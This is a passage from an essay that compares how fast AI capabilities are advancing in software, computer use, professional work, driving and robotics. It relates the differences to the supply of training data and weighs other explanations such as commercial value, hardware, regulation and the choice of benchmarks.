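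Models also do less well on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI published measurements of its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If a typical task in this range takes three hours and β is 0.6, this implies a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, roughly a seventeenth of a working week.

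Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index of general capability and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. OpenAI's curve for the research tasks gives a similar horizon of about 14 minutes.

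Naam attributes the gap to the limits of machine-marked tests, which suit tidy tasks better than messy real work, rather than to benchmark designers. This probably explains part of the gap, but the benchmark side of the comparison is an extrapolation, and some of the company tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The gap is mostly evidence about the level of capability rather than its rate of growth. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, but four months is a short period for judging a growth rate.

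The agents' performance was uneven even within OpenAI. They did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running finished models. The gap might come from a shortage of inference code in the training data, since AI companies keep much of their best inference code private. Ease of checking can't explain it, because an engineer can measure whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs.

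### Computer use

Agents have improved quickly at operating computers. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, and in March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a newer test, OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated timings, the newer model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

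If METR's 2025 trend had continued, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 would have grown to a little over an hour by November 2026. OpenAI's figures can't confirm this because they measure how long the model takes rather than how long a person would. But they are consistent with agents in this domain having mastered short tasks and now working on longer ones. Tencent's agent likewise did much better on a standard test than on long office tasks.

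Computer use had almost no ready-made training data, because the web contains countless pages but few recordings of people clicking through them. Developers have instead built replica websites and programs that check the final state of the computer. Performance was low in 2025 and has grown fast since then, as one would expect when developers start with little data but can produce more at low cost.

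### Professional work

Results for professional work depend heavily on who judges it and by what standard. In OpenAI's GDPval, models complete tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which is which. In September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Three months later, GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9%. But each task comes with the necessary files and clear instructions, which a real client may not provide.

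The Remote Labor Index is much harder, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

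These scores are low, but they have risen quickly. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task are

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β

Going from 2.5% to 15.8% multiplies the odds by 7.3. If all the projects were equally long, the horizon would have grown 7.3-fold with a β of 1, or 27-fold with a β of 0.6. Even if the whole rise took the 14 months to December 2026, the horizon would have doubled every three to five months, about as fast as in software. This calculation is very rough, because the first score represents only six projects and the newer agents also had better software around them.

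In February, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate some of his tasks, and AI failed all of them. Epoch later tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were earning 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), though that doesn't mean Epoch could use 65% of the work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

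Results from a wider range of occupations are lower. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% in July on a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covering more than 50 industries. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead left fields such as government and real estate out of its GDPx benchmark to concentrate on those where it expects AI to matter most. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, the domain with the most data.

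A user may get a better impression than these tests suggest. Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2 and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick writes that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Such gaps would also be harder to turn into training tasks, because a developer has to know what is wrong before writing a check for it.

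### Driving and robots

The 20-month doubling time for Tesla has no public successor for late 2026. Waymo's safety reports don't show how quickly its software is improving.

The level for driving also depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo had about 185 injury-causing crashes in 271 million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that gives a horizon of nearly four years of non-stop driving under METR's formula. The horizon would be far shorter if a failure were any moment when a cautious passenger would have taken the wheel. It therefore makes little sense to call driving "ahead" of software because its horizon is four years rather than a week.

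There is no accepted time-horizon series for robots that handle objects. METR collected data from RLBench, a simulated test of a robot arm, using the lengths of 18 demonstrations as the human times, but drew no conclusion about robots from it. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which covered 50 simulated household tasks, the winning entry earned 26% of the available marks. Individual studies have since reported much higher success rates on a few tasks. Chen and colleagues, for example, reached 81% on seven. The robots in these studies had practised the tasks, so the results don't show how well robots handle objects in general.

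### Ten domains compared

The table below rates ten domains on four sources of data, from 0 (very little) to 2 (plentiful). The ratings are judgements, not measurements. "Checking" means automatic checking, and "records" means material that existed before AI developers wanted it.

| Domain | Checking | Simulation | Deployment | Records | Total | Level | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | About a working week on METR's tasks | Doubles every 3 to 4 months |
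| Weather forecasting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Storm paths better than official forecasts | Three-day forecasts now match earlier two-day ones |
| Mathematics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Proofs of famous open problems | Competition horizon doubled every 3 months in 2025 |
| Strategy card games | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Over 90% wins at Slay the Spire's base difficulty | From struggling to 90% in six months |
| Computer use | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Similar to software in 2025 |
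| Driving | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Far fewer injury crashes than people (Waymo) | Doubled every 20 months (Tesla, 2025) |
| Research office work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 65% of marks on Epoch AI's tasks | Rising, but no comparable series |
| Freelance design and media | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15.8% of the mixed projects in the Remote Labor Index | Up from 2.5% in about a year |
| Robot handling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 26% on household tasks in simulation (2025) | No comparable series |
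| Research judgement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No useful test designs in METR's trial | No series yet |

The totals match the levels fairly well. AI's results are most impressive in the three domains with totals of 7 or 8, and it falls well short of professionals in the three with totals of 1 or 2. But the levels come from very different tests, and the totals count all four sources equally.

The totals match the growth rates much less well. Freelance work has a total of 2 and software has 8, yet on the rough calculation above both have been improving at a similar pace. Driving and computer use each have a total of 5, but in METR's comparison the time horizon for driving doubled about every 20 months, while the time horizon for computer use doubled about as fast as that for software.

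Distinguishing between sources of data helps to explain the pace of progress in driving. More computing power quickly produces more automatic checks and simulated attempts, but records are a fixed stock and deployment data accumulates in real time. A large stock of records should therefore raise a domain's starting level, while checking and simulation should speed up its later progress. Computer use had few records but is easy to check and simulate, so it started low and rose fast. Driving depends more on real journeys, which more computing power cannot speed up.

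Driving data also becomes less informative as the software improves. Suppose engineers need recordings of 1,000 failures to halve the failure rate. They need 100,000 miles of driving if the software fails once every 100 miles, and 10 million if it fails once every 10,000 miles. Each halving takes twice as many miles as the last, so the horizon can double only about as often as the fleet's total mileage does. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's 271 million miles would take about 16 months to double, which is close to Tesla's 20 months. Simulation can relax this limit by generating many variations of each recorded failure.

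Freelance work still does not fit the pattern. Developers had begun to spend more on data for photography, music and design before the scores rose, so the supply may have been growing even though the stock was small. Models may also have improved through transfer from other domains, or because they became better in general at seeing and using software. Anyone who picks the ratings after seeing the results can find some pattern among ten domains. The distinction between a starting stock and a growing supply would be more convincing if it predicted how fast scores would rise in a domain that nobody had yet measured.

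### Other explanations for uneven progress

Developers' priorities could produce much of the same ranking. AI companies want models that write code because their own researchers need them and customers pay for them. They would probably have put great effort into programming even if its data had been harder to make. The founder who told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for valuable, quantifiable work gave two criteria, and software meets both.

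Games help separate the effect of commercial value from the effect of easy checking and simulation. Slay the Spire is a video game in which players fight monsters with a deck of cards they build along the way. Beating it has almost no commercial value, yet Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. A computer can run and score the game perfectly, so this result supports the view that checking and simulation are important. The evidence would be stronger if developers were known to have trained on the game. If they didn't, the improvement transferred from other training.

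Commercial value also doesn't explain the pace of progress in self-driving. A car that could drive itself anywhere would be worth an enormous amount, and companies have spent heavily on building one for more than a decade, but progress has been slower than at card games. Commercial value can attract money, but companies still have to wait for traffic to occur before they can collect data from it.

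Older games show that perfect data doesn't guarantee fast progress either. Chess, Go and poker all have exact rules and clear results, but METR notes that computers surpassed the best people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and computers couldn't play it well until researchers had better methods and faster chips, even though there were plenty of games to learn from and it was easy to tell who had won.

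Hardware probably contributes to the slow progress in driving. The software has to run on a computer inside the car and react within a fraction of a second, so a carmaker can't switch to a model a hundred times larger, as a chatbot company can. The evidence on robot hardware is mixed. That people succeed when they operate robots remotely suggests that the arms and motors are adequate, but better touch sensors might improve both the robot and its training data.

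Regulation explains much less of how fast the distance between takeovers grew for Tesla than of the spread of driverless taxis. A regulator can keep a capable driverless car off the road, for example by requiring a permit for each new city. METR measured Tesla's distances with a human at the wheel, so owners did not need a driverless permit to drive those miles. Regulation has more effect on the supply of data, particularly in hospitals, where privacy law limits what a developer may collect.

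Some weaknesses may have little to do with the domain. The experts interviewed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also named unreliability and a limited ability to learn on the job. Small errors add up over a long task in any domain. In one trial, Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine, and it didn't make a profit. Prices, stock and sales are easy to record, so the failure seems more likely to come from the difficulty of acting sensibly for weeks among people who ask for discounts than from a lack of data.

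The choice of benchmarks affects all of these comparisons. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve performance on them with RL. Researchers may also prefer to build tests in domains where they expect progress soon. When they test a hard domain, they tend to pick the gradable parts, such as reconciliations in accounting or exam questions in medicine. This selection would make progress in domains with little data look faster than it is, and hide some of the divergence that the data theory predicts.

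Benchmarks mostly leave out the domains that would best test whether progress follows the supply of data. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR found that the benchmarks it examined did not cover most of the skills these jobs require. An evaluator could give a model the same information as a ward manager each morning, record which patients it would move or send home, and have experienced nurses compare its choices with the manager's. That would cost far more than scoring answers with a program, and the hospital would have to agree to share its records.
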